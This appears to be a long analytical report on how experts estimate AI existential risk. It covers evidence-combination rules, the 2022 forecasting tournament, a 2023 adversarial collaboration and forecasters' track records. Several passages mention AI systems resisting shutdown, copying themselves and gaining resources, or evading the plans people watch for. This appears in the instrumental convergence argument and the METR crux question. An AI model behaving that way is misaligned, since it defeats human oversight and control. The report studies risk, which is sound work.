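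Suppose one expert assigns a weight of 0.15 to catastrophe, the other assigns 0.20, and both assign the rest to no catastrophe. They agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 and on no catastrophe with a weight of 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, which leaves 0.29 in conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, so the belief and plausibility of catastrophe are both 0.03 / 0.71 = 4.2%. Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance, which gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%.

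Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence, but AI experts have often read the same papers. For experts who share evidence, Lohn recommends a form of geometric pooling, which gives about 17% for two experts with no ignorance. Sandia National Laboratories' *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory* (2002) surveys other rules. A policymaker could therefore hear "3%" or "32%" from analysts who started with the same two experts.

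The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh devised the best-known objection to Dempster's rule, which *Zadeh Example* works through. One doctor gives a patient a 99% chance of meningitis and a 1% chance of a brain tumour. A second doctor gives a 99% chance of concussion and a 1% chance of a brain tumour. Each rules out the other's main diagnosis, so the tumour is the only diagnosis both consider possible. That overlap has a weight of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, but Dempster's rule discards the conflicting combinations and makes the tumour certain.

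Ordinary probability theory gives the same absurd answer if an analyst treats the doctors as independent and multiplies their probabilities. The mistake is to treat both doctors as perfectly reliable when at least one must be badly wrong. If the analyst assigns each a reliability of 90% and counts the rest as ignorance, Dempster's rule gives a belief of about 47% for meningitis, 47% for concussion and 1% for the tumour. This is much more sensible, but the analyst has to choose the 90%, and much of the disagreement in disputes about AI is over how far to trust each expert.

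### Harms that nobody has thought of

All these methods assume that people know what they are estimating. Carpenter and colleagues doubt that assumption in *Dark Speculation*. Regulators of a new drug may not know how often it will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage looks like and how to measure it. Medicine took over a century to develop the vocabulary, tests and reporting systems needed to count such harms. Analysts of the most advanced AI have no comparable list of harms to start from.

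Looking at history doesn't solve the problem. Carpenter and colleagues warn of the "Lucretius problem", the tendency to assume that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen. They divide catastrophes into those that people have observed, those that people have only imagined, and those that "God alone knows". Their remedy is to move events from the last group into the second:

1. An agency writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, including the decisions that could have prevented it.
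2. A separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how likely the event is and how much damage it would do.
3. The agency adds these estimates to those for events that have already happened, publishes the result and starts on another story.

A simple version of their model shows how much an analyst who skips this work could underestimate the expected loss. Suppose one of the imagined catastrophes would happen every 50 years on average and cost $500 billion, for an expected loss of $10 billion a year. An analyst who notices only 30% of them would underestimate the loss by $7 billion a year.

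The idea has a partial precedent in terrorism insurance. A US government programme asks insurers to estimate their losses from invented attacks, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. The insurers estimate how much the attack would cost but not how likely it is, which is the half of the remedy that critics of AI forecasts find more troublesome.

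The probabilities would also be hard to judge because people can find a detailed description more likely than a vague one that includes it, as the "Linda" experiment showed. Carpenter and colleagues want detailed stories, which could seem too probable as a result. They hope that underwriters who had no part in writing a story will be sceptical of it, but in their own model the process can exaggerate the danger if the underwriters are anxious too. The total probability also tends to rise with each new kind of catastrophe the writers add, so it partly reflects how long they have been working. Some scenarios might also have to stay secret, because terrorists could learn from them and a misaligned AI could avoid the plans that people were watching for.

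A forecaster can avoid listing routes to catastrophe by asking about an outcome instead. The XPT's question about fewer than 5,000 survivors covers every route to extinction, including those that nobody has imagined. But the forecaster still needs some basis for estimating how much of the risk comes from unknown routes. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that no model can estimate the chance that the model itself is wrong, so this estimate is bound to be a guess. *Dark Speculation* also ends its procedure with probabilities, so it is best read as an argument for imagining possible routes before estimating probabilities.

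### False precision

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) object to using expert opinions about AGI in expected-value calculations. They argue that these calculations work best with frequencies, such as the results of repeated coin tosses, whereas surveys of experts about AGI collect personal opinions. Putting those opinions into the same formula makes the result look like a measurement.

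Narayanan and Kapoor are most concerned about calculations that include all future generations. In these calculations, even a 1% chance of affecting a practically infinite number of people outweighs any harm limited to the present, including human rights violations. They compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that a tiny chance of eternal reward makes it rational to believe in God.

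The problem with that calculation is the size of the stake. If the loss is infinite, any probability above zero gives an infinite expected loss, however accurately the probability is measured. Replacing the probability with words would not help someone who still thought the stake was infinite. If the stake is finite, the accuracy of the probability matters a lot. For 8 billion people, a 1% risk of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, and a 0.01% risk means 800,000. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that governments will take drastic measures because of the higher estimate when nobody can rule out the lower one.

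According to *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, many risk scientists recommend personal probabilities when no frequencies are available. Readers must then treat the figure as a statement of the assessor's beliefs, and comparing it with a coin or a die can help them understand its size. Giving a range makes the figure look less like a measurement, although the assessor also has to choose the ends of the range by judgement.

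AlgorithmWatch also worries that putting numbers on risks draws attention to those that are easy to model. Loi and colleagues describe a slower route to disaster, in which human rights violations weaken democracy, governments lose the ability to cooperate, and humanity fails to deal with an existential threat. They think this is about as plausible as a disaster caused by misaligned AI but gets far less attention, though they concede that showing such a bias would take empirical research. Forecasters could build a conditional tree for this route too, which would answer the complaint about neglect but still leave out the view that violating rights is wrong whatever the later effects.

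### Which objections also apply to words

Several of these objections to putting the risk at "10%" apply equally to saying that "AI could well destroy humanity". Both claims lack a reference class and a theory to support them, and both are vulnerable to the biases of people who study AI and to harms that nobody has imagined. The same problems affect a sceptic's claim that the risk is "negligible". A forecaster's record is even harder to check when the forecasts are in words, because nobody can score "could well".

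Other objections apply only or mainly to numbers. People tend to trust a figure more than a phrase because figures usually come from a sound method. An analyst can multiply a figure by an enormous loss and get an answer that looks exact, and later forecasters can easily copy the figure. A single probability also hides a distinction that ordinary language makes easily, between saying that something will happen and that it could. These are reasons to publish the method and how much is unknown along with the number, and for a government not to act on the number alone.

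People can misunderstand one another even when they use numbers. Lina Khan, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor, who would reserve the word "optimist" for people whose estimates are about a thousand times lower, cite this as evidence that people interpret the same figure in wildly different ways. But if Khan had said only that she was an optimist, they could not have known how much her use of the word differed from theirs.

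## Do disputes about AI risk turn on facts that will soon be known?

Lina Khan and her critics may have disagreed about little more than the meaning of "optimist". The 169 people in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave widely different probabilities even for events with written definitions. If their dispute depends on facts that will soon be known, they should be able to name those facts and expect to agree once they learn them.

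### The 2022 tournament

The tournament ran from June to October 2022. Participants forecast in four stages: alone, then in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's summary of its arguments. They had incentives to share persuasive arguments. Even so, the median expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, and neither group persuaded the other much. Rosenberg and colleagues add that the two groups often agreed about what AI would be able to do in the next few years, so the gap did not come mainly from different short-term expectations.

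Some readers blamed the tournament. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants were new to the arguments about AI extinction and could not absorb them while also debating a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, who took part, did not notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. McCluskey also admitted having half forgotten that intelligent people thought AI was mostly hype, and being unprepared to argue with them.

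### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute designed its 2023 adversarial collaboration partly to test these complaints. A journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in the December 2025 issue of *Risk Analysis*, according to Longterm Wiki's *Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*.

The organisers chose eleven sceptics who had put AI extinction below 1% in the tournament and had explained their forecasts well. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. To find them, the organisers started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study.

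Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with somebody from the other side. They summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes together. Between calls they argued on a private forum, where moderators stepped in a few times when the tone became combative. Most of the sceptics also attended three question-and-answer sessions with experts on AI risk. Over the eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

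By the end, the sceptics' median estimate had risen from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. The highest estimate among the sceptics was 2% and the lowest in the concerned group was 2.4%, so the two groups still did not overlap.

Much of this small movement had little to do with the debate. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six said that, in the weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously than these participants had expected. Another had learned that the arrival of *Homo sapiens* was less deadly for other human species than they had thought.

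Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them. One sceptic, who had started at one in a hundred million, thought there was about a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change this forecast, almost certainly upwards. Expected upward and downward changes to a consistent forecast should cancel out, so this sceptic concluded that the forecast was too low and multiplied it by ten.

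Small changes of view are common in adversarial collaborations. The scholars surveyed in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* rarely gave up their original theory, though some said they had learned when their own intuition held and when their opponent's did. Those scholars could run new studies together, as Hertwig and Kahneman did with the Linda problem, but nobody in 2023 could run an experiment on human extinction.

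Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the gap that remained. The two sides might not have engaged with each other's arguments, or they might disagree about what will happen by 2030, what will happen later, or how the world works in general.

### Did the two sides understand each other?

At the end of the project, every participant listed the three best arguments on each side, and the two groups' lists largely matched. For the sceptical side, both groups said that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100, that killing everyone is hard, and that the arguments for danger are mostly theoretical. For the concerned side, both said that nobody knows how to align advanced AI, that progress has been faster than expected, and that developers have incentives to be careless. Both also mentioned instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very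 different goals would all tend to seek resources and resist being shut down.

The match was not perfect. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary noticed that the sceptics' version left out the first argument on the concerned group's list, that many things must go right for humanity to survive. The omission matters because this argument is a direct answer to the sceptics' point about how many things must go wrong. Some participants also thought the other side had misunderstood them, and three of the eleven concerned participants were dissatisfied with the sceptics as a group.

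The study's summary calls the evidence against poor engagement "moderate", while its conclusion calls it "strong". "Moderate" seems fairer, because people can repeat an argument correctly without having thought through its implications. Still, the study makes it hard to claim that the sceptics had never heard the case for concern.

### What could be known by 2030

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The organisers turned 33 of them into questions to forecast in about ten minutes each, and four into questions to forecast in about an hour each. The table gives the median answers to some of these questions. For comparison, the concerned group's median estimate of the risk was 25% at the start, and the sceptics' was 0.1%.

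| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance it happens | Concerned: risk if it does | Sceptics: chance it happens | Sceptics: risk if it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
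| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 25% | 10% | 0.1% |

The most promising double crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown. Answering this question would reduce disagreement more than answering any other for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. No other question ranked first for more than seven pairs.

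Answering even this question would remove only about 5% of the disagreement between a typical pair. Two participants, under the aliases Blake and Yael, put the risk at 0.2% and 22.9%. If evaluators find these abilities, Blake would move to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, widening the gap. If evaluators do not find them, Blake would hardly move and Yael would fall to 19.4%. Both think the second outcome is more likely, so on average they should expect the gap to shrink by about one percentage point.

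The concerned participants disagreed among themselves about what a "yes" would mean. Some thought it would show that dangerous AI was close, and others that evaluators were catching problems in time. The wording may also cause problems in 2030. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought that one condition would be much harder to meet than the others for advanced models that run on specialised hardware, since humans would need a team of engineers to do the same thing.

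Several popular topics were not cruxes. The median member of each group would not change their estimate after learning whether AI had become a partisan issue in the US, or whether the US government required tests of AI systems before release. Many participants thought that growth of 4% a year had little to do with AI risk, or that it would not be very surprising.

Each side also cared most about the opinions of people like themselves. Among the questions due by 2030, the most valuable for the concerned group was whether alignment researchers would become less worried, and for the sceptics it was whether superforecasters would become more worried. Of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers, seven would not change their estimate whatever the researchers decided. One said that these researchers reasoned very differently and had not been convincing so far, so a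 change in their views would not be a good reason to follow them. The answer to this question would probably push the two sides further apart.

These results suggest that no single fact due by 2030 will settle the dispute, but they do not show how much all the facts together could help settle it. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about one event at a time, and several surprises in the same direction might change minds much more than one would. Participants may also have missed better questions. Even so, the median concerned participant's own best question, once answered, would remove only about 5% of their uncertainty about catastrophe, and the median sceptic's only about 10%.

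### A crux that resolved early

Another question was whether AI would be responsible for solving a famous open problem in mathematics by 2030. The eligible problems were the Collatz conjecture, the unsolved problems from David Hilbert's 1900 list, and the unsolved Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize.

This has now happened. "Why would you ruin your career?" (Live Science, September 2026) reported that about 10,000 of OpenAI's AI agents had taken 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. In November 2026, AI also helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is on both Hilbert's list and the Millennium list. Under the study's rules, a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers must still agree that AI supplied the key steps before the answer is formally "yes".

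In 2023 the median sceptic gave this event a 20% chance and the median concerned participant gave it 10%. If their other answers were accurate, the event should make almost no difference to the dispute. The median sceptic put the risk of catastrophe at 0.12% if AI solved such a problem and 0.10% if it did not. The concerned group's median was 20% if AI solved it and 23.75% if it did not, so they expected to be slightly less worried after a success. Only a new survey of the same people could show whether they reacted as they predicted.

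There are reasons to doubt that the concerned participants could predict how events would change their estimates. They had mostly expected new AI policies to make little difference, yet three of them lowered their estimates within weeks because of the political response to AI. Their answers also depended on how long they thought about a question. For a scenario with two AI-caused disasters, the second larger than the first, their median estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe after the disasters was 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question and 17%, below their starting estimate, when they spent an hour. Individual answers in the longer exercise ranged from 6% to 90%.

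Most of the other questions, including the one about METR, allow until 2030 for a "yes".

### Agreement over a thousand years

The two sides gave much closer estimates when they considered a longer period and a wider set of bad outcomes. At a participant's suggestion, the organisers asked how likely AI was to cause extinction, halve the population, or leave the median person's well-being below 4 out of 10.

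| When one of these outcomes first happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

In the bottom row, the median concerned participant put the chance of a very bad outcome within a thousand years at 40%, and the median sceptic put it at 30%. The sceptics' medians for the three periods add up to more than that, nearly 40%, which can happen because each median may come from a different person.

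The two groups agree on this partly because the question is broad. The concerned group's median forecast of the chance that AI would intentionally cause extinction before 2100 was 12%, while the sceptics' was 0.02%. The bad outcome the sceptics thought most likely, at 4%, was that people would use AI to make life miserable, for example through a surveillance state. Two people who both expect something terrible may want very different precautions if one is thinking of extinction and the other of dictatorship.

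Both groups also expected AI to become very capable, and gave about a 90% chance that it will outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450. Three of the eleven sceptics said "never".

Sceptics gave several reasons for this long delay. The last few per cent of tasks might be the hardest to automate, as developers of self-driving cars have found. AI might also need better robots before it could gain much power in the physical world, and people might choose not to use the most powerful systems. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that by 2100 people will have developed powerful AI but not deployed it widely, compared with 4% for the median concerned participant. The concerned group replied that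 AI could act through computers or hired humans, and that AI able to do research would speed up its own development.

Much of the dispute is therefore about facts, but they may take decades to become clear. If humans are still firmly in charge after 2045, the concerned group will have reason to think that it was wrong about the speed of change, but a board deciding whether to release an AI system next year has to make its decision long before then.

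Even a clear answer might not reduce disagreement if the two sides interpret it differently. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants how likely the world economy was to grow by more than 15% in any year up to 2070. The concerned group's median was 43% and the sceptics' was 2%, and every sceptic gave a lower probability than every concerned participant. For the concerned group, the question's value of information was about 9% of the maximum, higher than that of any question due by 2030. But participants disagreed about what such growth would mean. Ten of the 22 would see it as a sign of more danger, because they thought AI able to transform the economy would also be able to do great harm. Eight would see it as a sign of less danger, because it would show that people had learned to control powerful AI. The other four would not change their estimate. For a typical pair, learning the answer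 would increase the disagreement by about 5%.

### Is it a difference in worldview?

Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that much of the remaining disagreement comes from beliefs that are not specifically about AI. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that long chains of reasoning about the future are usually wrong. The concerned group tended to start from the observation that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction. Both sides accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or that people would survive alongside something more intelligent than themselves.

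One participant described the same difference as a choice between two calculations. Sceptics listed the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiplied their probabilities, which gave a low risk of extinction. Concerned participants did the same with the things that must go right for humanity to survive, and got a high risk. The choice of list affects the estimate as much here as it did for Bates's six steps.

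This explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it, because it did not measure participants' worldviews separately from their opinions about AI. The researchers inferred the worldviews from what participants wrote while arguing about AI, so the two were likely to match. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary similarly argued that the concerned participants have a different worldview if they trust long theoretical arguments on most subjects, but may just be making an exception for a conclusion they already hold if they trust such arguments only on AI.

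Another reader thought the difference in style might result from the disagreement. People who expect the future to resemble the past can point to history, but those who expect a break with it have to offer a theory, whatever kind of evidence they normally prefer. A third reader accepted this but did not think it helped the concerned group's case, because long arguments about the future usually fail, and this one had not persuaded people with excellent forecasting records. This reader also suspected that AI safety researchers were more prone to bias than superforecasters, since the researchers' work would be far less important if the risk were small.

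Rosenberg and colleagues also argue that if the two sides disagreed only about facts, people would have changed their minds when they learned new ones. But they admit that participants received little new evidence from eight weeks of reading and discussion. When news arrived in spring 2023, three of the eleven concerned participants lowered their estimates because of it. The lack of convergence is therefore consistent with both a difference in worldview and a disagreement about facts that nobody yet knows. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by asking the same people for unrelated forecasts and seeing whether the same divide appears, and Rosenberg and colleagues suggest a study of this kind.

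### What twenty-two people can represent

The organisers selected participants who disagreed with each other. People who put the risk between 1% and 10% were largely absent, so the study cannot show how far apart AI experts are in general or how common either view is. The organisers also selected people who were willing to collaborate and good at explaining themselves, so a random pair of opponents might understand each other less well.

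A small group can also miss uncommon reactions. None of the eleven concerned participants raised their estimate. If a tenth of all concerned experts would have raised theirs, there would be about a 31% chance of finding none among eleven, even if the participants had been chosen at random.

The researchers tested how much the ranking of cruxes depended on chance by repeatedly drawing new groups of eleven from the existing answers, so that some people appeared several times and others not at all. The concerned group's two most valuable questions, about economic growth and alignment researchers, nearly always ranked near the top. Among the sceptics, the question about superforecasters ranked above each of the others in about three-quarters of the draws, but much of the order below it was due to chance.

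A sample like this can still disprove a general claim. In 2023, people on both sides discussed AI risk with capable opponents for weeks and mostly kept their views. This contradicts the claim that anyone who spends enough time on the arguments for AI risk will come to share the concern, and the claim that concerned people have never had to face a good forecaster. People can therefore disagree about AI risk without being ignorant of the arguments or isolated from opponents, though the sample does not show how often either causes the disagreement elsewhere.

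### Causes, forecasts and values in interviews

Published interviews let researchers include more speakers without needing them to take part in a study. A September 2026 version of *Why They Disagree* covers 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast. It compares the reasoning behind 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with that behind 106 pessimistic ones. Language models split each argument into premises, including ones the speaker seemed to assume without stating, and looked for premises that contradicted each other. They then picked out the root disagreements, those that would remain if the speakers settled all their other differences.

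| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| What will happen | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| What is true now | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| What is good or bad | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Definitions make up the rest. The speakers often mentioned current facts but seldom disagreed about them. Forecasts caused more than twice as much disagreement as their share of the premises would suggest, and values caused less than their share would suggest.

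Evidence may not soon settle a dispute about causes or forecasts. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but LeCun thinks the risks of AI are manageable, while Yampolskiy thinks nobody can guarantee control of a superintelligent AI. They disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure. These are questions of fact, but the second might get a clear answer only after a disaster.

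The study has its own selection problem, since all the speakers were guests of one podcast host, whose conversations often concern science and technology. The models compared more than 9,000 pairs of arguments, but these pairs reuse the same 193 conclusions, so the sample is much smaller than it seems. Human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 arguments that the models had extracted. This supports the extraction but does not test whether the models correctly sorted disagreements into causes, forecasts and values. The sorting matters because speakers often leave their values unstated, and the models had to infer about 42% of the premises about what is good or bad.

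*Why They Disagree* cites the 2023 collaboration as independent support for the finding that values matter little. That support is limited because the collaboration asked how likely a catastrophe was, which leaves little room for moral disagreement. People who agree on the probability may still disagree about how much growth or freedom to give up to reduce it.

The source of the podcast guests' disagreements also varied with the risk they were discussing. Nearly half of the root disagreements about jobs were over forecasts, mostly whether new work would replace the old as it had after earlier inventions. Employment figures should eventually settle much of that. Values and definitions seemed to play a larger part in disagreements about AI companions, although there were too few arguments to be sure. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion app Replika, argued that such software can reduce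 loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman was concerned because he thought real human contact was preferable. In the study's reading, Huberman accepted that users felt less lonely but questioned whether relief from an artificial partner was the right thing to measure, which more data on loneliness would not settle.

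## Does accuracy on short-term questions justify trust in long-term risk estimates?

When evidence can't settle a dispute in time, people often ask who has been right before. Most of the sceptics in the 2023 collaboration were superforecasters, and some readers saw their records as a good reason to accept their low estimates of AI risk. That reasoning assumes that someone who is accurate about the next few years is also more likely to be right about 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the 2022 tournament partly to test that assumption, and by September 2025 it could score some of the forecasts.

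### The first scores from the 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, on subjects such as AI, renewable energy, carbon capture and nuclear weapons. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups among them was 0.18 standard deviations, which chance could explain. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

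Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to what actually happened.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU, an exam covering many academic subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
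| AI reaches gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| **Average** | **24.6%** | **9.7%** |

Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The experts expected faster technological change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

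Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which may have been enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. The scores are therefore limited evidence about catastrophes. Someone who assumes the world will carry on as before will get excellent scores on questions about disasters until one occurs.

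### Accuracy and beliefs about risk

The institute also compared people's short-term accuracy with their estimates of long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. So far, neither people who worry about AI nor people who don't can claim a better overall record.

Forecasting skill and beliefs about risk could still be related, because luck can account for much of a person's score on only 38 questions. If only a quarter of the variation in scores came from skill, a true correlation of 0.2 between skill and beliefs about risk would appear as 0.1. Many of the questions also had nothing to do with AI.

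*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the most worried participants did stand out in another way, as their forecasts were unusually extreme for the distant future but not for the near future. The paper suggests that people look more freely for evidence that confirms their views when no result will soon prove them wrong. A more charitable explanation is that someone who expects danger only from systems far beyond today's has no reason to make unusual forecasts about the next three years. But that doesn't explain why the same participants also overestimated how worried other people were about the long term.

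The next large set of tournament questions will have answers in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

### Forecasts that AI has already overtaken

More recent forecasts have the same bias. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most. Experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that what the leaders predicted would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months.

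| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Median LEAP expert in 2025: 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, at an annual rate | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
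| AI solves an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

The FrontierMath forecasts and the latest results do not refer to quite the same test. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, an update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Any wrong official answers would have lowered every model's earlier scores. But AI was ahead of the forecasts even before the update. Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the LEAP panel, had predicted 32% for the end of 2026, and the best model had reached 40% by the end of 2025.

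Todd blames two mistakes for the low forecasts. First, Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024, because it was unclear whether the faster trend would last. Second, Todd misjudged how benchmark scores rise. When a score doubles at regular intervals, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%, so low scores can make progress look slower than it is.

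Todd chose which forecasts to include and had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so the sample is not neutral. But it does include correct predictions by most forecasters, including Todd, that AI would have little effect on economic growth and employment by now.

### A solved problem that still counts as unsolved

LEAP's question about the Millennium Prize problems shows how much a forecaster's score can depend on a question's exact wording. In 2025 the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving one, or substantially helping to solve it, by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. For 2040, a quarter of the experts put the chance at 30% or less and another quarter put it at 81% or more.

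Murphy and colleagues collected the panellists' reasons. Many with low forecasts thought that existing kinds of AI could recombine known techniques but not produce the new ideas these problems require. Those with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in a January 2025 interview that his company was close to solving one of the problems and that people would see the result within 12 to 18 months. Some sceptical panellists dismissed this as company publicity. OpenAI, rather than Google DeepMind, published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem 20 months after the interview, only two months later than Hassabis had predicted.

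Other panellists gave low forecasts because of the question's rules. A problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, accepts the solution, and the institute waits at least two years after publication before accepting one. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that he gave only a 2% chance for 2027 because of this rule. He gave 40% for 2030, twice the panel's median, and 80% for 2040.

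A solution that OpenAI published in September 2026 can't qualify before September 2028, so the answer for 2027 will almost certainly be "no". Mayland's 2% forecast for that date will then get a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0004, but so would a 2% forecast from someone who thought AI was hopeless at mathematics. Anyone using the scores to decide whom to trust would have to read the explanations to tell the two forecasters apart. Even the answer for 2030 is uncertain, since the institute took more than seven years to award its only prize so far.

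### How the panel changed its mind

Good forecasters should change their estimates when events surprise them. LEAP tested this in its eighth survey, in April and May 2026, by repeating a question from the summer of 2025. The question was how important AI will be by 2040 on the forecaster Nate Silver's ten-level scale, which puts electricity at level 8, as a "technology of the century", agriculture at level 9, and the rise of humans at level 10.

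The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took both surveys. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's hardly changed. About 74% of the experts and superforecasters stayed within one level of their earlier answer, 15% went up by more than one level, and 11% went down by more than one level.

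The superforecasters raised their estimates more than the experts did, and on some questions they now expect faster progress than the experts do. The median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2028, while the median expert said 2030. METR measures the length of these tasks by how long they take a human expert. Superforecasters also gave a slightly earlier date for AGI, 2047 against the experts' 2050. Both dates assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists.

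Even the new forecasts soon looked low. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best model could complete tasks of an hour and a half. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could complete tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

### AI systems as forecasters

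AI has also become much better at forecasting. The leading systems usually combine several language models. A typical system breaks the question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and discards anything irrelevant. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and produces a final probability.

The Forecasting Research Institute compares AI systems with superforecasters on a test called ForecastBench. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, found that superforecasters were still modestly ahead. They mention a podcast in which Nate Silver predicted that AI would need 10 to 15 years to catch up with the best humans, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two.

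AI systems may have taken nine months to reach parity with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's July 2026 *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, which often involve one-off events.

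A serious weakness of the comparison is that the superforecasters last made predictions for the test in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that they also worked mostly alone, though they do better in teams, and rarely updated their answers. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the result, but the institute itself acknowledges that its estimate becomes less reliable with time.

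Newer results from Metaculus avoid this problem because humans and AI systems answered the same questions at the same time. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to rule out chance. The professionals had led by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still each beat every AI system.

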